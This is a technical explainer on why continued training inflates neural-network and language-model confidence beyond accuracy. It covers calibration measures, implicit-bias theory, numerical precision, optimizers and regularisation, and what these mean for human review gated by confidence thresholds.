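# Why continued training inflates model confidence, and what that means for oversight that relies on uncertainty

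## What is a model's confidence, and how is it checked?

A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of several categories. A language model is also a kind of classifier, because at each step it picks the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. Both give every option a probability, and the model's confidence is the probability of the option it outputs. Longer training often raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy, which matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

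The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a system of this sort. Every year it receives more than 200,000 descriptions of injuries at work and has to assign codes to each one. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and broke an arm. That injury is coded as "fractures", "arm" and "fall, slipping". Since 2021 the bureau has used a language model, which it trained further on its own records, to propose the codes. If the model's confidence clears a threshold, the bureau takes the model's code; otherwise it uses a person's. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically rose from 26% in 2014 to 89% in 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*).

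Suppose the threshold in such a system is 95%, and engineers then train the model further. More codes clear the threshold, and fewer reach a person. This is good if the model has become more accurate, but if it has only become more certain, mistakes that a person used to catch now go straight into the statistics. These mistakes are high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers above the threshold at which a system accepts answers unchecked. The share of codes accepted automatically rises in both cases, so the bureau would need another way to find out whether the model had become more accurate.

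### From logits to confidence

A neural network's last layer gives each option a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results (set out in full in Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). For example, if options A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model answers A with 66.5% confidence.

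Only the differences between logits count, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the largest logit among the others. Here it is +1 if A is correct and −1 if B is, and a positive margin means that the model has answered correctly. In training, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output that occurred. Multiplying all three logits by two, and then by three, has this effect:

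| Logits of A, B, C | Confidence in A | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95.0% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The answer is A in every row, but with a 95% threshold, the first row goes to a person and the last barely passes. Larger logits lower the loss when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong.

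Temperature is a number that all the logits are divided by, so a temperature of 3 turns the last row back into the first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising a classifier's temperature always increases its uncertainty. A higher temperature never changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Checking this takes many answers, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether 95% confidence was too high.

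To check this, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for all the groups. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made a one-number summary of the diagram their main measure, and it has stayed the standard one. This is the expected calibration error (ECE): take the gap in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. For twenty answers in three groups:

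| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.125. The model is underconfident in the bottom row, but this does not offset its overconfidence elsewhere because ECE ignores the sign of each gap. Twenty answers are far too few for a real check. If a perfectly calibrated model gave ten answers at 95% confidence, it would get eight or fewer right about one time in twelve.

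Checking calibration requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Most benchmarks already supply both, but developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 did include them.

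### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A threshold is useful only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table above has 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 38 pairs and ties in 28, so the AUROC is (38 + 14)/84, or 0.62.

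A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives two right answers at 99% and 98% confidence and two wrong ones at 97% and 96%. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet average confidence is 97.5% and accuracy is 50%, so with all four answers in one bin the ECE is 0.475. A 95% confidence threshold would let both errors through, although a 97.5% threshold would stop them. AUROC doesn't detect the overconfidence because it depends only on the order of the answers. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proves that any rescaling of confidence that keeps this order leaves AUROC unchanged.

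A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average without helping anyone choose which answers to check. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several sources of confidence on 842 questions, using small models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 after the researchers adjusted it on separate data. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence groups. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, so anyone who chose a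 method by ECE alone would have picked the less useful one.

### What ECE can hide

ECE depends on how many bins the analyst chooses, and wide bins can hide miscalibration by averaging overconfident predictions with underconfident ones. Pooling different kinds of question can do the same on a larger scale. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the reliability diagram for all decisions together is close to the diagonal, even though the model is underconfident by 0.05 on one group of decisions and overconfident by 0.22 on another.

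For a system that relies on a confidence threshold, miscalibration matters more at high confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues point out that ECE counts a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy equally at every confidence level. Five points of overconfidence raise the error rate from an expected 45% to 50% when confidence is 55%, but double it from an expected 5% to 10% when confidence is 95%. A single wrong answer given at 99.9999% confidence among a thousand answers can add at most 0.001 to the ECE, however much harm it causes.

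Recent models can also be worst calibrated when they report the highest confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found that almost all of them had their largest calibration gaps at the two highest confidence levels. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 at the highest level. An evaluation meant to support a confidence threshold should therefore report the error rate above that threshold.

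### Four readings of a language model's confidence

A classifier with three options has one obvious confidence. A language model that writes sentences has at least four, and they often disagree.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token (a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which language models read and write). The next-token probability of the letter A is computed the same way as in the example with three logits.

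The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length. Three tokens at 90% each give 73%, and thirty give 4%. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 90% in both cases. The text before the answer also affects the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. The scores also ranked the answers differently, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change was not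 only one of scale.

Both of these readings attach to a particular wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings with three probabilities and one meaning. Semantic confidence gets around this by sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 amount to Paris, semantic confidence is 70%. (Semantic entropy, a related score, measures how widely the samples scatter over different meanings.)

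Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model writes out, such as "I am 80% sure". It is often all that a user sees, and it can depend heavily on how the model is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for it in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats put the answers in the same order. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. Under that scoring, passing is the better choice only when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Larger models may be more consistent. A result about confidence in one sense may not hold for another, so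 a study that reports "confidence" needs to specify which sense it measured.

### Training stages and proper losses

"Training a model further" can also mean several things. Pretraining fits a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which produces a base model. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the cross-entropy loss to example answers. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people, or a second model trained to predict people's judgments, rate more highly. Its common forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check for correctness, such as code that passes its tests.

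Developers combine these stages in different ways. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, went through pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, mid-training on about 1.9 trillion, reinforcement learning in five separate domains, and only then supervised fine-tuning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training.

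How a training stage affects a model's confidence depends largely on whether it uses a proper loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Cross-entropy is one example. If an event happens 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.93 for 95%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, is not a proper loss. Its expected value for the same event is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for 100%, so minimising it leads to false certainty. Pretraining and SFT use a proper loss. Nakkiran and colleagues note that RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not, and that theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them.

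Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration, though. Błasiok and colleagues construct a simple case in which a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression, a basic classifier that minimizes cross-entropy, produces a miscalibrated forecast because that forecast has a lower loss. The classifier can fit only one shape of curve, and in this case the curve of that shape with the lowest loss is miscalibrated.

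The loss on the training data also differs from the loss on new cases. The loss is lowest at the true probability when averaged over everything that could happen, but a training set records only one outcome for each example. A model flexible enough to treat every example separately therefore gets its lowest training loss by moving the probability of each recorded label towards 100%, even on questions where a new case of the same kind would have a different outcome three times in ten.

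## Why does gradient descent keep enlarging the logits?

Finite logits never give any option a probability of exactly 100%. So if a model can lower its training loss by moving the probability of every recorded label towards 100%, larger logits always lower the loss a little more. Multiplying all the logits by a common factor s, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/s, isolates this effect while keeping the model's answers fixed.

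### How the loss changes with scale

Call the logits z, and the logit of the true option z_true. The cross-entropy loss on one example is

log(sum of exp(s × z) over all options) − s × z_true

and its derivative with respect to s is

mean logit − z_true

where the mean weights each option's logit by the probability that the model gives the option at scale s. At any finite scale every option keeps some probability, so (unless all the logits are equal) the mean lies below the largest logit. If the true option has the largest logit, the derivative is negative and a larger s lowers the loss. For the earlier example, with logits 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C:

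| Scale s | Mean logit | Derivative if A is correct | Derivative if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | −0.42 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 1.85 | −0.15 | +0.85 |
| 3 | 1.95 | −0.05 | +0.95 |

The derivative for a whole training set is the average of the derivatives for its examples. When the model gets every training example right, this average is negative at every finite scale s, and the loss approaches zero only as s goes to infinity.

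If the model gets even one training example wrong, the loss is lowest at a finite scale. Suppose that ten training examples all have the logits 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and that A is correct for nine of them and B for the tenth. The average derivative of the loss with respect to the scale s is −0.32 at s = 1 and +0.05 at s = 3. It crosses zero near s = 2.4, where confidence in A is 91%. As the scale grows, the nine right answers contribute less and less to the derivative, while the wrong one contributes more. The logits grow without limit only if the model can fit its training data perfectly.

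### The maximum-margin theorem

Training adjusts the weights and has no separate control for s. But in a linear classifier, doubling every weight doubles every logit, so gradient descent can always enlarge the logits by scaling up the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed what happens as this continues in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

They start with two options and a weight vector w. For an input x, the score w·x is the logit of one option minus the logit of the other. Flip the sign of every input in the negative class, and a positive score always means a right answer. The theorem has three conditions:

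- The training data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every training example a positive score.
- The loss falls smoothly towards zero as the score rises, with an exponential tail. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−score)), which is cross-entropy for two options, does this.
- Training uses plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with a small fixed learning rate and no penalty on large weights.

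The starting point does not matter.

The weights cannot converge to finite values. Let w* be a vector that separates the data. Each gradient step adds positive multiples of the inputs to w, and every input has a positive dot product with w*, so every step moves w further along w*. The gradient is therefore never zero at any finite w. But on a smooth loss like this one, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives the gradient to zero, which can happen only if the scores of all the training examples go to infinity.

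The theorem gives the path that the weights follow after t steps:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In this theory, an example's margin is its distance from the boundary. That distance equals its score divided by the length of w, so lengthening w does not change it. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, solves for the same boundary explicitly, while gradient descent approaches it even though the loss has no term for the margin.

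The nearest examples determine the direction of w because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a high score u contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−u). Suppose one example lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 2. When w has length 1, their weights are e^(−1) and e^(−2), so the nearer example counts 2.7 times as much. When w has length 10, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example counts 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples (the support vectors) have an appreciable effect. The long-run direction is then a sum of positive multiples of the support vectors, which identifies it as the maximum-margin solution.

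The loss falls as 1/t, while the length of w grows as log t and the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand, but only doubles the length of w and halves the gap. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that getting within a small distance ε of the maximum-margin direction can take a number of steps exponential in 1/ε.

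Rough alignment comes much sooner. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations in which the direction of w came close to its limit early on, while the length kept growing. It also proves a bound on the time this takes, though only for moderately accurate alignment. A linear classifier's answer to any input depends only on the direction of w, but its confidence also depends on the length, so confidence can keep rising long after most of the answers have stopped changing.

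The weights grow even if the loss doesn't have an exponential tail. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that any loss that keeps falling towards zero as the score rises has no finite minimum on separable data. Whenever gradient descent minimizes such a loss, the weights go to infinity. However, if the tail is polynomial rather than exponential, they may not approach the maximum-margin direction.

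Soudry and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth with more than two options, for almost all separable datasets. Here ŵ is the smallest set of weights that puts the true option's logit at least 1 above every other. For the nearest training examples, the true option's logit exceeds the highest other logit by log t plus a bounded amount, so the gap between the model's confidence and 100% shrinks roughly as 1/t.

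All these results concern training examples, and the model gets every one of them right, so near-certainty about them is no mistake. The theorem has nothing about test data or about wrong answers. It predicts growing confidence, and whether that becomes overconfidence depends on how the model does on inputs outside its training set. Nor does it apply to data that no model can separate, such as text in which the same opening has several different continuations. (A version of the argument does apply to DPO, which uses a logistic loss on pairs of answers.)

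### An example with one data point

Suppose the training set has a single input, x = 1, in the positive class. The score is then the weight w itself. Use the exponential loss e^(−w), which has the same tail as the logistic loss, and let the steps become infinitely small, so that t is continuous time (this limit is called gradient flow). Starting from w = 0:

dw/dt = e^(−w), which gives w = ln(1 + t)

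The logistic confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), or (1 + t)/(2 + t).

| Time t | Weight w | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 9,999 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The classifier has the right answer as soon as training starts, so further training doesn't improve its accuracy. It passes a 95% confidence threshold at t = 18. From then on, each hundredfold increase in training time adds about 4.6 to the logit and divides the gap between confidence and 1 by roughly 100. Training on the logistic loss instead gives the same confidence in the last two rows, to the digits shown.

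### Deep networks

In many deep networks, scaling up all the weights also scales up the logits, though not in proportion. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property if they use ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and have no bias terms. L is then the number of layers, so doubling the weights in a three-layer network makes the logits eight times as large.

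Lyu and Li assume that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. For the exponential loss, the squared length of the weights then grows at a rate of

2L × (sum of q × e^(−q) over the training examples)

where q is the example's margin in logits. Every q is positive when the network gets every example right, so the weights can only get longer. This is the scale derivative from above with its sign reversed, multiplied by 2L because the calculation is now in terms of the weights. The length of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L). Since the logits scale with the L-th power of that length, they grow as log t, just as they do in a linear classifier.

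The result about direction is weaker for deep networks. The margin, adjusted for the length of the weights, never falls, apart from a small smoothing correction, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Those conditions do not guarantee even a local maximum. Vardi compares this to knowing that an optimizer reaches a point with zero gradient without knowing whether it is a minimum. This matters little for confidence, because the logits grow either way.

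Large networks can often meet the assumption of 100% training accuracy; Lyu and Li note that good image classifiers can fit even random labels. The assumption of exact c^L scaling fails for many modern networks because they have bias terms or residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to some of these networks, if they come close to this scaling and separate the training data strongly enough.

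Soudry and colleagues measured how the last layer's weights grew in a convolutional network trained without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The length of the weights was 13.6 after 50 passes through the data, 20.3 after 400 and 27.5 after 4,000. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passes, though unevenly. Training error was zero after 2,000 passes, but over the next 2,000 the length still rose from 25.9 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003.

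Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) examined individual updates in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Grokking is the sudden appearance of good test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained small fully connected networks and a one-layer transformer, mainly on addition modulo 113, with 40% of all number pairs as training data. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates increasingly aligned with the direction that only scales the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, where 1 would mean an update that only scaled the logits. This is very strong alignment, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero.

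They then removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. The rest of the gradient still lowers the loss, but no longer by simply lengthening the weights. With this change, the transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, in a setting where test accuracy usually does not improve at all without weight decay. So in these tasks, the growth in scale was holding back useful learning. But small arithmetic problems are unusually easy to fit perfectly, so gradients may well align less with the weights in ordinary training.

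### What happens when the numbers run out

In theory the logits never stop growing, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. The softmax involves such a sum, so once the true option's logit is far enough ahead of the others, the computed probability is exactly 1, and both the loss and the gradient on that logit are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. In their experiments, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began, which happened sooner with 16-bit arithmetic and later with 64-bit.

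Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated how large a lead triggers the collapse. They measure the lead against all the other options combined, which for two options is the difference between the logits. The last two columns below give the confidence at each lead and the time when the one-point example would reach it.

| Number format | Lead at collapse | Confidence | Time t in the one-point example |
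|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | 99.6% | about 240 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 99.999994% | about 16 million |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 1 − 10^(−16) | about 9 × 10^15 |

Training runs that use bf16 often still compute the loss in 32 bits, and the limit on confidence is then too high to matter in practice.

Rounding can also make the logits grow faster. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grokking or Glitching?* that after the collapse, the gradient on the true logit is zero but the gradients on the other logits are not. Normally these gradients sum to zero. When they don't, the average of the output layer's weights starts to drift, and so does the average of the features that feed into that layer. Each drift reinforces the other, and both can grow exponentially. This growth is a poor guide to confidence, because a change in the average output weights adds the same amount to every logit,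 which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The same caution applies to their experiment with a language model of 110 million parameters, which they trained without weight decay. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss computed in 32 bits and 498 in 64 bits, so here higher precision went with larger logits. But confidence depends on the differences between logits, which the mean doesn't measure. The tokens with a loss of exactly zero are better evidence, since zero loss requires the correct token's logit to be far above the others. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step, or 3%, had zero loss, many of them in fixed phrases such as "example.org". That small share fits with the remark by Barron and colleagues that such large leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

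### Other optimizers

Most deep learning uses Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, plus a small constant ε, which is 10^(−8) by default in PyTorch. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradients shrink, but Adam's steps stay nearly full size until the gradients are about as small as ε.

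As a result, the logit grows much faster under Adam. In the one-point example with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam takes roughly 19,000 steps to bring the logit to 18.4, where the gradient equals ε. Gradient descent with the same learning rate takes about 100 billion. The logarithmic growth in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues therefore underestimates how quickly a model's confidence can grow under Adam.

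Adam also leads to a different boundary. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximizes another kind of margin, which divides the score by the largest weight instead of the length of the weight vector. That result assumes ε is zero, while earlier work with a positive ε had found the ordinary maximum-margin boundary. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results. With a small positive ε, the weights first approach the largest-weight boundary and turn towards the ordinary one only much later. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε), but real progress towards the ordinary boundary takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. Many training runs would presumably end before that.

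Batch size can also affect which boundary Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the ordinary maximum-margin boundary when it processes one example at a time. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks trained with Adam or the newer optimizer Muon, and again the weights grow without limit. The optimizer affects how fast the logits grow and which boundary the model ends up with, but none of these optimizers stops the growth without some further restraint.

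### Weight decay and label smoothing

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2) × (squared length of the weights) to the loss, where λ sets the strength. In the one-point example, the total becomes e^(−w) + (λ/2)w², which is lowest where e^(−w) = λw. This gives w = 3.39 (96.7% confidence) for λ = 0.01 and w = 7.23 (99.93% confidence) for λ = 0.0001. Any positive λ makes the best logit finite, but a small λ still allows very high confidence.

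AdamW, a common choice for language models, applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradient step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges when training on the full dataset, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in magnitude, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. With λ = 0.1, for example, every weight ends up between −10 and 10.

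Even when each weight is limited, the logits can become very large because a network has many weights. Barron and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 using AdamW with weight decay λ = 1, after correcting the rounding problem. They predicted that the true option's lead would stop growing near log(1/ε), where the shrinking gradient steps balance the decay. For ε of 10^(−8), 10^(−12) and 10^(−16), the predicted leads were 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured leads were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the lead kept rising past these values. Weight decay therefore bounded the logits, but even the lowest of these bounds corresponds to a confidence of about 99.999998%, and people probably choose ε without considering its effect on confidence.

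Label smoothing limits confidence more directly. It lowers the target for the recorded label from 100% to, say, 90% and spreads the rest over the other options. With three options and targets of 90%, 5% and 5%, the loss on an example is lowest when the recorded label's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 18, or about 2.89. Scaling the logits up beyond that point raises the loss, even though the answer is right. Stopping training early also keeps the logits finite, but it doesn't change the loss, which would still be minimized only as the logits grew to infinity.

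Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyze label smoothing and other penalties on the logits. In a linear classifier, such a penalty gives every training example the same finite best score, and training brings the scores as close to it as the data allow. Weight decay instead penalizes the length of the whole weight vector, so each example's score depends on the other examples. In their simulations, once any penalty was present, strengthening it changed the length of the weights a lot but their direction only slightly. Two classifiers with different amounts of smoothing can therefore give almost the same answers with very different confidence.

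## When does growing confidence become overconfidence?

Larger logits do harm only on cases that a model gets wrong. A model that fits its training data perfectly often still gets some new cases wrong, because training data contain coincidental patterns that don't repeat.

Suppose people sort items into categories A and B and pick the wrong label one time in five, at random. In a group of similar items that all belong in A, about 80% will be labeled A and 20% B, and nothing about an item shows which label it will get. The best forecast of the next label is then A, with 80% confidence.

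A large model can beat this forecast on its training data by memorizing the label of every item. Suppose that it gives each new item the label of the most similar training item. It then answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so it matches the new item's recorded label with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Longer training doesn't change these answers, but it does enlarge the logits. If the model is equally confident about old and new items, the result is:

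| Confidence in every answer | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 2.95 | 0.32 |

The training loss falls with each row of the table, while the test loss is lowest in the first row. Even if every test label were correct, the model would still be overconfident, because its accuracy would be 80%, far below its confidence. A model that generalized better, memorizing the exceptions but answering A for every new item, would also be overconfident. It would match only 80% of the noisy labels, with confidence close to 100%.

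In the last row the ECE has reached 0.32, the model's error rate. The same limit applies to other classifiers, because once confidence is close to 100% on every input, all the answers fall into the top bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to the error rate. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network large enough to fit its training data must approach this limit if cross-entropy training never stops. Such a network would end up calibrated only if it made no errors on new cases. Noisy labels make some errors unavoidable, but ordinary mistakes also leave the model overconfident.

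### Stopping in time

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In their model, the inputs x follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and the label y is +1 or −1 with probability

Pr(y given x) = 1/(1 + e^(−y × w\*·x))

where w\* is the true weight vector. The classifier has exactly the right form, so all it has to learn is w\*. Two more conditions create the problem. The true logits w\*·x are moderate in size, so even a classifier that used w\* would get a fixed share of new cases wrong. And the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. It is then possible to solve w·x = y for all the training examples at once, whatever their labels, so the training data are always separable. By the maximum-margin theorem, the weights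 grow without limit.

Their calibration error is the average, over all inputs, of

(the model's probability − the true probability)²

This measure is stricter than ECE. A constant forecast can have an ECE of zero, but its error by this measure is positive whenever the true probability varies between inputs. In the noisy-label example, a near-certain prediction of A has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a near-certain prediction of B has an error of 0.64. Weighted 80% and 20%, these average to 0.16.

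The first result is that gradient descent is calibrated if it stops at the right time. When w\* has finite length, the right time is when the training loss first falls to the loss of w\* on the same data. Past that point, the classifier fits the recorded labels better than the true probabilities do, a sign that it is fitting accidents of the sample. In the noisy-label example, the true probabilities have a training loss of about 0.50, so a model with a loss of 0.01 is far past that point. At the stopping time, the expected loss on new data exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows, and the calibration error is at most half of this excess. A second stopping rule, which uses only the most important components of w\*, extends the result to every problem of this type.

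The proof shows why stopping helps. Let L be the training loss, η the learning rate and u any fixed weight vector. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with small steps satisfies

|w(t) − u|²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + |u|²/(2ηt)

While the training loss is above L(u), this implies |w(t) − u| ≤ |u|, so w(t) is at most twice as long as u. Setting u = w\* shows that just before the stopping time, the weights are at most twice as long as the true ones.

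If training never stops, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new data goes to infinity. Wu and colleagues prove this for any sequence of weights whose length goes to infinity while their direction converges. The model's probability for almost every input then goes to 0 or 1, but the true probability lies strictly in between. The loss goes to infinity because the model always gets some share of new cases wrong, and its loss on those grows in proportion to the length of the weights. The lower bound on the calibration error depends on how noisy the labels are, not on the number of examples, so more data doesn't help as long as the model can still separate them. The loss rises slowly, however, because the length of the weights grows only with the logarithm of training time.

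Stopping early can also improve accuracy. For one class of these problems, Wu and colleagues show that the error rate of any classifier that fits the training data perfectly exceeds the minimum by at least a constant divided by roughly the square root of log n, where n is the number of examples. Halving that bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many examples to get equally close to the minimum.

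Their simulation has 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The first 100 components of w\* are 1 and the rest are 0. The variance of the inputs is 1 in the first dimension, 1/4 in the second, 1/9 in the third and so on. With these numbers, even w\* would get about 29% of new cases wrong. During training, the test loss and test error both fall close to their minimum, then rise again once the classifier fits all the training data.

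Stopping early resembles adding an L2 (weight-decay) penalty, and training for ten times as many steps is roughly like making that penalty ten times weaker. Wu and colleagues compare the weight vector after t steps with the one that minimizes the penalized loss at strength λ = 1/(ηt). The early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalized one, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In the earlier example with one data point, stopping at t = 100 gives a weight of 4.62, and a penalty with λ = 0.01 gives 3.39.

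Nobody can apply the stopping rule directly, because it requires the training loss of w\*, and w\* is what the training is supposed to find. Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for a stopping time tuned as well as possible. In practice, engineers tune the stopping time on data held back from training (a validation set).

### When confidence outruns skill

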